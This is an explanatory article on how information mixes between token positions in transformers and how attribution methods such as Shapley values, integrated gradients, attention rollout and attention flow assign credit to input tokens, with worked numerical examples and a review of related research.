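# Tracing token contributions through the layers of a transformer

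## How does a transformer mix information between tokens?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly every large language model in use today. It takes in a text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. In every layer, a token's vector can take in information from the vectors of other tokens, so after the last layer the vector for "bank" can reflect whether the text was about rivers or money. The model computes its output from these final vectors. In a chatbot, the output is a probability for each possible next token.

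An attribution is a score for each input token that measures its contribution to a chosen output. Someone who asks whether a model rated a film review as negative because of the word "dull" or because of the film's title is asking for an attribution. These scores are harder to get because each token's vector takes in information from other tokens as it passes through the layers. Seeing how much it takes in requires looking inside a layer.

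### One phrase through one layer

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the phrase "the key to the cabinets" as an example. The next verb should be singular because its subject is "key", but the nearer noun "cabinets" suggests a plural. If each word is one token, the phrase has five positions, or places in the token sequence.

The model first looks up each token in a table to get a vector called the token's embedding. Both occurrences of "the" get the same embedding, so many models add a second vector that depends only on position to distinguish them. Each layer then outputs one vector for each position, called the hidden state at that position.

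The next step is attention, the only one that moves information between positions. An attention head is a small unit that does this in two parts. The query-key computation compares the hidden state at one position, such as position 5 ("cabinets"), with the hidden state at every position it may read, and produces a raw score for each. The softmax function then converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose the raw scores for the five positions are 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1. Then "key" gets a weight of about 56 percent, "cabinets" itself about 21 percent, and the other three tokens just under 8 percent each. These weights form one row of the head's attention pattern, which has a row for every position.

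The attention weights determine only which positions a token reads from. The information it copies from them depends on the value path, a linear map that is fixed after training and so is the same for every input. The head applies this map to each hidden state, multiplies the results by the attention weights and adds them up. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that choosing which tokens to move information from is a separable computation from choosing what information to move.

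A layer has many heads, each with its own attention pattern and value path, and the layer sums their outputs. The residual connection then adds this sum to position 5's existing hidden state. Next, the MLP, a small nonlinear network, processes each position separately and adds its output to that position's hidden state. Before both attention and the MLP, most current models normalise the hidden state, which means they rescale it to a standard size to keep training stable.

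In symbols, following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, but with the normalisation written out:

$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j} a_{ij}^{l,h}\, N(x_j^{l-1})\, W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(N(m_i^{l})\big)$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, a row vector of $d$ numbers, and $x_i^{0}$ is the embedding. $H$ is the number of heads and $h$ counts them. The index $j$ runs over the positions that $i$ may read. $a_{ij}^{l,h}$ is the weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. $W_{OV}^{l,h}$ is the $d \times d$ matrix of the value path, $N$ is the normalisation, and $m_i^{l}$ is the state halfway through the layer, after attention and before the MLP. The weights come from the query-key computation:

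$$a_{ij}^{l,h} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left( \frac{N(x_i^{l-1})\, W_{QK}^{l,h}\, N(x_j^{l-1})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} \right)$$

$W_{QK}^{l,h}$ is a second trained matrix, and $d_h$ is the dimension of the smaller space in which the head compares tokens. For an input $z$, the MLP computes $g(zW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are trained matrices and $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately.

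Changing a token also changes the weights $a_{ij}$, so the attention step is not a plain weighted sum with constant weights. The normalisation $N$ also depends on its input. It divides by a number computed from the whole vector, so the scaling of each part of the sum depends on the other parts.

The model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

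Some models depart from these formulas. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines softmax attention layers with linear attention layers, which do not apply a softmax to their weights. The models in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) have four parallel residual streams instead of the standard one. BERT, an older model used for much of the evidence below, normalises after the residual addition instead of before the attention step.

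### Encoders, decoders and paths

In an encoder such as BERT, $j$ can be any position, so each position receives information from both its left and its right. In a decoder, the type behind chatbots, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting all other weights to zero. Without it, a decoder being trained to predict the next token would already have access to that token.

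Because of the mask, the hidden state at position $t$ in a decoder depends only on tokens 1 to $t$, at any depth, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally. So the state above the first "the" can't contain anything about "key", while the state above "cabinets" can contain information about all five tokens. It needs to, because the model predicts the verb from that state.

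A path is a route from an input token to an output, with one step per layer. At each step, it either stays at its position or moves to another through attention. Staying includes both the residual connection, which keeps the position's old hidden state, and the position's attention to itself. In a two-layer decoder, there are four paths from "key" at position 2 to the last position, 5, because the position after the first layer can be 2, 3, 4 or 5. The number of paths grows very fast with depth.

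Suppose that in layer 1 the position of "to" attends mostly to "key", and that in layer 2 the position of "cabinets" attends mostly to that of "to". The layer 2 attention pattern would have a strong link between "cabinets" and "to", even though the word "to" doesn't help in choosing between "is" and "are". Much of the information that moved along that link may have come from "key". The attention pattern of a deep layer describes how information moves between hidden states, so we can interpret it in terms of tokens only if we know what each hidden state contains.

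Abnar and Zuidema measured how much this matters. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence is singular or plural, which it did with 96 percent accuracy. Then they replaced each input token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In layer 1, ranking the tokens by their attention weights from the position that feeds the classifier gave much the same order as this test, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 over 2,000 sentences. In layers 2 to 6, the average correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29. It varied a great deal between sentences (the standard deviations are around 0.4 to 0.5), so a later layer's attention weights may happen to match the test for a given sentence, but nobody could tell that from the weights alone. The model is tiny by present standards, but the correlation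 dropped after a single layer of mixing, which suggests that the problem doesn't require great depth.

A second difficulty arises when a text has more tokens than a head has internal dimensions (64 in BERT). *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that infinitely many different attention patterns then generally give exactly the same head output, so part of the pattern has no effect on later computation.

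### How much of a token stays at its position?

The residual connection is the main reason to hope that position $j$ keeps representing token $j$, and within a single layer it appears to. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of an attention block, without the MLP, into one vector from the position itself and one from all other positions, and compares their lengths. The other positions accounted for 18.8 percent on average in BERT-base and 16.2 percent in RoBERTa-base, a close relative. An estimate based on attention weights alone would have been 96 or 97 percent.

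But BERT-base has twelve layers. If each kept 81 percent and the shares simply multiplied, about 8 percent would be left at the top.

Brunner and colleagues measured the accumulated mixing in BERT-Base, using 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a paraphrase dataset. For each hidden state, they computed how much it changes when each input embedding changes slightly, and expressed each token's effect as a share of the total. The median share of the token at the hidden state's own position fell from 30.6 percent after layer 1 to 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12. That token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30 percent of positions.

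The final figure is close to the crude 8 percent, but that is probably luck, because the two measurements differ by more than a factor of two at the start. Kobayashi and colleagues find that each layer keeps four fifths of a token's own contribution on average, while Brunner and colleagues find that less than a third remains after layer 1. Some of the gap comes from how they add up the contributions of other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from all other positions, which can partly cancel, and then take the length of the sum. Brunner and colleagues take a length for each token separately, about 58 tokens in an average example, and then add the lengths, so nothing cancels. Their measure also includes the MLP and the way a changed token shifts the attention weights. Both are reasonable ways to measure how much of a state comes from its own token.

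Brunner and colleagues also tested whether a deep hidden state can be used to identify the input token at its position. They trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings and looked for the nearest match. At the last layer, this method found the right token 93 percent of the time. The test was fairly easy because the match only had to beat the other tokens in the same example, not the whole vocabulary. The input embeddings also included position, which may have helped. Even so, 93 percent is high given that the token contributes around a tenth of the hidden state.

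*LLMs Explain't* (January 2026) is much more critical of the assumption that token identity persists. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues set out to use attention patterns to study how models relate words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog", but gave up when they checked what the deeper states contained. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity (a measure of whether two vectors point the same way) between a hidden state and its original embedding had "dropped substantially". The attention maps also still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention computation and swapped positions. The second finding is more worrying for anyone who judges an attention map by eye.

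The first finding matters less than the paper suggests. The paper gives no figures for the drop, but the drop is believable because *LatentLens* (2026) reports that the similarity of text tokens to their own input embedding is often below 0.4 by layer 4. But a low cosine similarity doesn't mean that the token's identity is lost. In BERT, directly comparing states with embeddings also worked worse and worse after layer 4, while the trained linear map could still identify the token, because the model had moved the information to different directions in the vector space. As the cosine similarity falls, though, it becomes less justified to treat the deep vector as if it were still the word.

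In decoders, the vector also changes because the state above a token must eventually predict the next token. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) matched the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to the nearest vocabulary items, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In the early layers they mostly got the input token, but from around layer 17 of 26 they more often got the next token. A state can also represent a word that was never an input token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when models receive text as single characters, many of the whole words can be read from the hidden states.

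### A recoverable token may contribute very little

Being able to recover a token's identity from its final state doesn't show how much the token contributed to that state. In BERT, if 30 percent of tokens are not the main contributor to their own final state, and the linear map fails on only 7 percent, then for roughly 23 percent or more, the state still identifies its token although another token contributed more to it.

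In principle, the hidden state at the last position identifies every token of the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard decoder, for all but a vanishingly small set of possible trained weights, two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at that position. They looked for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. With access to the states of all positions at one layer, their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error. But the theorem only requires the states to differ, and the difference can be tiny. After the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart. A token that leaves a trace of that size could be recoverable and still have no noticeable effect on whether the model writes "is" or "are".

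A token may also contribute a great deal to a hidden state and still be hard to recover from it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to identify the current and preceding tokens from the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. Nikolaou's theorem implies that the information is still there in some form, but a linear classifier can no longer recover it. Feucht and colleagues think the model has likely overwritten the separate pieces with a representation of the whole name, to which both pieces would have contributed a great deal.

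The layer at which information moves between tokens also matters. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave three decoders of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as what month comes four months after January. At one layer at a time, they pushed the hidden state at the starting month towards a different month. This changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, changing the state at the final position worked instead. By then the answer no longer depended much on the state at "January", regardless of what that state still contained, because the information needed for the answer had already moved to later positions.

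This process repeats many times. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists six open models with 40 to 88 layers and 32 to 96 heads per layer. An attribution for "the key to the cabinets" consists of five numbers, one per token, for a single output, such as how strongly the model prefers "is" to "are". The model never computes these numbers, so an attribution method has to work back through dozens of rounds of mixing and, at each one, assign shares of a blended vector to the tokens.

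## What could a token's contribution mean, and when is there one answer?

A mathematical problem is well posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes little when the data change little. Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea in the early twentieth century for the equations of physics, but it also applies to attribution. There, the data are a model, a text and a chosen output, and the solution is the list of scores, such as the five for "the key to the cabinets".

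It is easy to produce a list of scores but harder to get a unique one, because people use the word "contribution" for at least four different things. Provenance is where content came from, such as which token supplied the information that the subject is singular, if the last hidden state represents it that way. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the embedding of "key" changes very slightly. Removal is how much the output changes when "key" is deleted or replaced with a neutral marker, which is what Abnar and Zuidema measured. Credit is each token's share of the difference between the output for this phrase and the output for some neutral text, with the five tokens' shares adding up to that difference.

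### Three small functions

Two inputs are enough to show when these definitions of contribution give different answers. Let *a* and *b* each be 0 when absent and 1 when present. The baseline, or point of comparison, is (0,0), and the input is (1,1).

When *a* and *b* are both 1, the function 2*a* + 3*b* gives 5. Removing *a* lowers the output by 2, and removing *b* lowers it by 3. The gradient, which is the list of derivatives with respect to each input, is 2 and 3 everywhere. So *a* contributes 2 of the 5 and *b* contributes 3, and there is no reason to split the credit any other way.

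The product *ab* is 1. Removing either input makes the output 0, so each input gets a score of 1, and the scores sum to twice the output. Gradient times input, a common sensitivity score, multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it and also gives each a score of 1. These calculations are correct, and the output does depend on both inputs, but the scores can't be shares of it.

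Provenance for *ab* depends on what *a* and *b* are. An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors. If *a* is the weight and *b* the value, it is natural to freeze *a* (hold it at 1) and say that all the content came from *b*. That gives 0 to *a* and 1 to *b*, while freezing *b* would give the opposite. The formula is symmetric, so choosing which to freeze requires knowing how the network computes the product. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed a basic requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. Freezing violates this requirement, but that may be acceptable for provenance, which concerns the inside of the network. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), some attribution rules for transformers hold attention fixed and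 pass scores back through the value path only, while another also passes them through the query-key computation.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and the output is their maximum, which is also 1. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so measuring contribution by removal gives each a contribution of 0, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. A review that calls a film "dull" and "boring" may work like this, since either word could be enough for a negative rating. The gradient doesn't exist at (1,1), because raising *a* raises the output but lowering it has no effect, so defining contribution by the gradient gives no answer here.

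### Shapley values

The best-known rule for sharing credit comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the players of a game one at a time, crediting each with the change it causes when added, and averaging each player's credit over all possible orders. In the product, the first input added gets 0 and the second gets 1, while in the maximum the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so its average credit is ½ in both cases.

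For $n$ tokens, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all tokens, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, minus the output when none are. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares sum to the total, a property called completeness in the attribution literature. Interchangeable players get equal shares. A player that never changes anything gets zero. If a game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

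*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, which builds every game from simple ones that have value 1 only if all members of some group are present. In each simple game the conditions force an equal split within the group, and the condition on sums then determines the split in every other game. The product *ab* is one of these simple games. For inputs of 0 or 1, the maximum equals *a* + *b* − *ab*, so each input gets 1 − ½ = ½.

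If we fix $v$ and accept the four conditions, the credit question has exactly one answer. Computing it exactly requires the output for every subset of tokens, which means 32 subsets for "the key to the cabinets" and over a million for 20 tokens. Sarpong and Commey call exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond 20 tokens. Most practical methods sample orders or subsets instead.

Another option is to choose a $v$ that takes less compute. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) builds $v$ from attention weights multiplied by gradients, which avoids running the model on every subset. In one version, $v(S)$ is a sum of one number per token, and each token's Shapley value is its number. This makes the division trivial, but the sum may not behave like the model, and Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that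 the scores are only as faithful as this substitute. They also note that other researchers have proved that attention flow, which the next section explains, is a Shapley value and that raw attention weights are not.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a different way to share credit, for functions with derivatives. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the effect of each input along the way:

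$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, $x$ is the input, and $t$ is the fraction of the path travelled from $x'$ to $x$. For the product, the point at $t$ is $(t,t)$, and the derivative with respect to *a* is *b*, which equals $t$. Its average along the path is ½, so *a* and *b* each get ½. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, because together they add up all the changes in $f$ along the path.

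Integrated gradients uses a path because the gradient at the input itself can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a derivative of only 0.034 at 1. Gradient times input would give this input a score near zero, while integrated gradients gives it the full 0.993. The same problem can arise when a language model already gives its answer a probability near 1. For a token, integrated gradients treats each coordinate of the embedding as an input, and the user adds up the coordinates' scores. Most points on the path don't correspond to any word.

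For the maximum, the straight line runs along *a* = *b*, where the derivatives don't exist. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that for networks with such kinks, integrated gradients agrees with its result for smoothed versions of the network. Smoothing gives ½ and ½ here. But if the input moves to (1.001, 1), *a* is larger along the entire path and gets all the credit, and at (1, 1.001) *b* gets all of it. The Shapley values are stable on the same function, since in either case the larger input gets about 0.501 and the other gets 0.5. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as continuous, but under the original assumptions, which include a differentiable function.

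Plain gradients have this problem throughout networks built from ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Such a network consists of many linear pieces, and the gradient jumps at the border between two of them even though the output doesn't.

| | 2*a* + 3*b* | *ab* | max(*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | undefined |
| Shapley values | 2, 3 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
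| Integrated gradients | 2, 3 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ (after smoothing) |
| Freezing the multiplier | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 or 0, 1 |

In the last row, the multipliers of the sum are already constants, and *a* is the multiplier of the product. The maximum in effect multiplies the larger input by 1 and the smaller by 0. If the inputs are tied, either one could be multiplied by 1 and the other by 0.

The answers agree when the output is a linear function of the inputs. Removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients also agree whenever the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, even if the terms are nonlinear. Removal scores add up to too much when inputs interact, as in the product, and to too little when inputs are redundant, as in the maximum. Both are common in language; "not good", for example, is an interaction.

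Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree. For $ab^2$, Shapley values are still ½ and ½, because they depend only on the outputs with each input fully present or absent. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ to *a* and ⅔ to *b*. Other path methods can give different shares. For the plain product, a path that raises *a* first and then *b* gives 0 and 1, which also add up to the total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients was the unique method of its kind. They repair the claim with four alternative sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within some class of methods. As with Shapley values, the answer is unique for someone who accepts the conditions.

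### What counts as absent?

All these numbers used (0,0) as the baseline. If the baseline for the product is (1,0), *a* doesn't change between baseline and input, so integrated gradients assigns 0 to *a* and 1 to *b*. Sarpong and Commey use this example to show that two attributions of the same prediction can differ without either being wrong. The attribution from (0,0) explains why the output is 1 when it could have been 0 with nothing present, while the one from (1,0) explains what *b* added once *a* was there.

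Text has no obvious zero baseline. The baseline for "key" could be a vector of zeros, an average embedding, a marker for an unknown word, or "keys". Swapping in "keys" changes the grammatical number and little else, so it works well for studying the model's choice between "is" and "are". An unknown-word marker removes the noun altogether, so the score also reflects whatever else the model does with the noun. Some methods average over many baselines from the training data. In work that Sarpong and Commey cite, switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to a mean baseline could change the sign of most scores. They don't count this as a failure as long as the researcher states the baseline. That seems right, but it means a score is hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

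Another difficulty is that partial removal often produces inputs that never appeared in training. If *a* and *b* always occur together in the data, then (1,0) and (0,1) never occur, yet the removal scores and Shapley values above depend on the model's outputs for those inputs. One alternative is to define $v(S)$ as the average output over realistic texts that contain the tokens in $S$. This requires a good model of such texts, and it generally gives different Shapley values unless the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not independent. Sarpong and Commey cite a catalogue of at least four different "Shapley values" used to explain models.

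Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey sorts attribution methods by five choices: what absence means, what to compare the input with, which path to follow, which nearby inputs to try, and which quantity to conserve when passing scores back through the layers. Not every method needs all five, but every method makes some assumptions. The survey cites a study in which six methods, applied to the same predictions, had a median rank correlation below 0.5. According to Sarpong and Commey, such disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices.

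Removal and Shapley values with the same baseline always give the same scores for 2*a* + 3*b*, so if they give different scores for a model, its inputs must interact or overlap. But the difference doesn't show which score to use. The survey still describes attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, partly because it isn't clear whether the unit should be a token, a longer span or a whole document.

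### The impossibility theorems

Even after someone has chosen a credit rule and a baseline and computed the scores correctly, the scores may not show how the output depends on each feature (an input variable, such as a pixel). In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for a large class of methods, increasing a feature with a positive score doesn't necessarily increase the output, and the output can depend on a feature with a score of zero.

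The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores sum to the output minus its average over the baseline. Linear here means only that when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

There are two further assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline must sometimes take values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour near the input, it contains models that behave that way there and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

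Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and gets that number as its score. The one-feature case shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness makes the score $f(1) - f(0)$. The function $f(x) = x$ gets a score of 1 and is rising at the input. A function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls with a slope of −1, also gets a score of 1 but is falling at the input. In a model with many features, the construction can make the output depend on just one of them, and linearity then forces the same score.

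The main theorem follows from this. Consider any test that uses only the score to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects one behaviour when that behaviour is present, and its specificity is the probability that it doesn't report that behaviour when the other is present, both for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

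A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no such test has a better guarantee than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks than on the constructed ones. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores revealed the direction in which to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. None of the datasets contained text. The proof is for continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

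The theorems have several exceptions. For linear models, most methods, including all complete and linear ones, recover the behaviour exactly. The gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. Running the model repeatedly can also detect sensitivity. In one example with ten features, where the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90 percent probability, and with no false alarms, that a 5 percent change in the features moves the output by more than 1 percent. The removal question for tokens needs only one extra run, which gives the exact answer once someone has chosen a replacement for "key".

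The theorems also leave the scores valid as shares of credit, but they rule out inferring sensitivity from those scores without further assumptions. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorems more loosely, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement among methods is therefore unavoidable. But in the constructed examples, all complete and linear methods give the feature in question the same score, and that score is still uninformative about sensitivity. Agreement between Shapley values and integrated gradients is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a token changed.

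*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but also a positive result for methods that score groups of features. In both the product and the maximum, removing *a* and *b* together lowers the output by exactly 1, so the pair has a clear score, but how much each token contributes remains unanswered.

### Is attention an explanation?

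A 2019 dispute about attention weights was largely about uniqueness. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. They argued that if the weights explained a prediction, very different weights should change it. They kept a trained network's hidden states fixed, searched for the most different attention weights that changed the prediction by at most 0.01, and often found extremely different ones. In one negative film review, the network attended mostly to "waste", but attending mostly to "was" gave the same output. Jain and Wallace concluded that the two words couldn't both be responsible.

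They also compared the weights with two other measures of importance. On a set of film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving out each word. For a simpler network that didn't mix words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the lower correlations came from the mixing of words in the hidden states, which also happens in the later layers of a transformer.

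Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They replied that an attention pattern is offered as one possible explanation. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the network combines their 179 weights into a single score, so it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same result. The original weights also come from trained parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained model would produce them.

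Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models that imitated the original predictions while using different attention, although the patterns were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. They also used attention weights from different models to guide a simple classifier that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights, which came from the imitating models. On one medical dataset, the adversarial weights did just as well as the original ones. They concluded that trained attention captures something about which words matter, but that anyone who wants one true account of a prediction should be cautious because alternatives exist.

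The two sides were partly answering different questions. A model computes only one set of attention weights for a given text, but many other sets would have produced the same prediction, so we can't read the actual weights as shares of responsibility based on the prediction alone. Jain and Wallace themselves allowed that several explanations might be plausible at once, and Eggen and colleagues still described the question as contested in 2025.

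Brunner and colleagues identified one source of non-uniqueness, which is that different attention patterns can give the same head output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes it by subtracting the part of a pattern that has no effect on that output, which leaves the same result for every pattern that gives the same output. This doesn't resolve the 2019 dispute, because the alternative patterns there only had to preserve the final prediction. Two patterns can lead to the same prediction through different head outputs, and such patterns still differ after the subtraction.

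## How do attention rollout and attention flow work?

A deep layer's attention pattern connects hidden states that already blend several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace such patterns back to the input. Attention rollout multiplies the patterns of all layers together. Attention flow treats the patterns as a network of pipes and finds how much could flow through it from each token. Both need only the attention weights from a single run of the model. Methods that measure effects more directly need gradients, many extra runs or a second trained model, as *RIFT* (2026) notes, so rollout in particular is attractive as a first look that takes little computation.

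### One graph for both methods

Both methods start from a layered graph. The bottom row of nodes represents the input tokens, and each layer adds a row with one node per position. Each node is linked to every node in the row below that its position can attend to. In a decoder, these are the nodes at the same position and at earlier ones.

Each link needs a single weight, but a layer has many heads, so Abnar and Zuidema average the heads' attention patterns. They then add the residual connection. If $V$ is the table of hidden states and $W$ the averaged pattern, they write the layer's output as $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of $W + I$ sum to two, so they halve everything:

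$$W^{l}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{ij}^{l,h}, \qquad A^{l} = 0.5\,W^{l} + 0.5\,I$$

Half of each position's weight now stays at that position, and the other half follows the attention pattern.

Take a two-layer decoder with three tokens and these matrices:

$$A^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.35 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

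Attention rollout and attention flow include the residual connection by halving each position's attention weights and adding 0.5 to its weight on itself. In layer 2, for example, the last position attends to the three positions with weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, which become 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6.

### Rollout

Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of a hidden state that came from the node below. The weight of a path is the product of its links, and a token's score is the sum over all paths from that token to the output. Matrix multiplication does this sum automatically:

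$$R = A^{L} A^{L-1} \cdots A^{1}$$

$R_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for the final hidden state at position $i$. In the example, token 1 can reach the last position in three ways:

- It stays at position 1 in layer 1 and moves to position 3 in layer 2, which gives 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.
- It moves to position 2 in layer 1 and to position 3 in layer 2, which gives 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105.
- It moves to position 3 in layer 1 and stays there, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

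The total is 0.215. Token 2 has two paths, with weights 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so it gets 0.425. Token 3 has only one path, which stays at the same position in both layers, so it gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The three scores sum to 1, as rollout scores always do, because every row of every matrix sums to 1.

Almost half of token 1's score comes from the path through position 2. Less than a quarter comes from the last position's attention to position 1 in layer 2, so the top layer's attention pattern alone would leave out most of the token's influence.

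These scores are exactly right for an imaginary model in which each layer only replaces every hidden state with a weighted average of the previous layer's hidden states. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, writes this model as $X^{l} = A^{l} X^{l-1}$, where $X^{l}$ is the table of hidden states after layer $l$. The last hidden state in the example would then be 0.215 times the first embedding plus 0.425 times the second plus 0.36 times the third. Rollout's possible error depends on how much a real transformer differs from this model.

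### Flow

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that a link can carry. A flow sends material through the graph without exceeding any link's capacity, and every node between the two ends passes on exactly what it receives. An input token's score is the largest possible flow between that token and the output.

A single path can carry only as much as the link with the least capacity. For token 1, the three paths can carry 0.05, 0.3 and 0.1, so its flow is 0.45. For token 2, they can carry 0.35 and 0.3, so its flow is 0.65. Token 3 has a flow of 0.6. These scores sum to 1.70 rather than 1 because the method solves the problem separately for each token, so several tokens can use the same capacity.

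The paths from one token share no links in this small example, so their capacities add up. In deeper models, paths overlap. If two paths could each carry 0.3 but share a link with capacity 0.35, they carry only 0.35 together. A maximum-flow algorithm repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and sends flow along it, rerouting earlier flow where that makes room, until no such route is left.

A token's flow score can never be lower than its rollout score. Suppose one unit starts at the output and splits at each node in proportion to the attention weights as it moves down through the layers. No node ever holds more than one unit, so no link carries more than its weight. The rollout scores therefore correspond to a permissible flow. Rollout estimates how much of a token reached the output, while flow gives an upper limit on how much could have reached it. In the examples that Abnar and Zuidema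 plotted, rollout concentrated on a few tokens, and flow spread the weight more evenly over the most attended ones.

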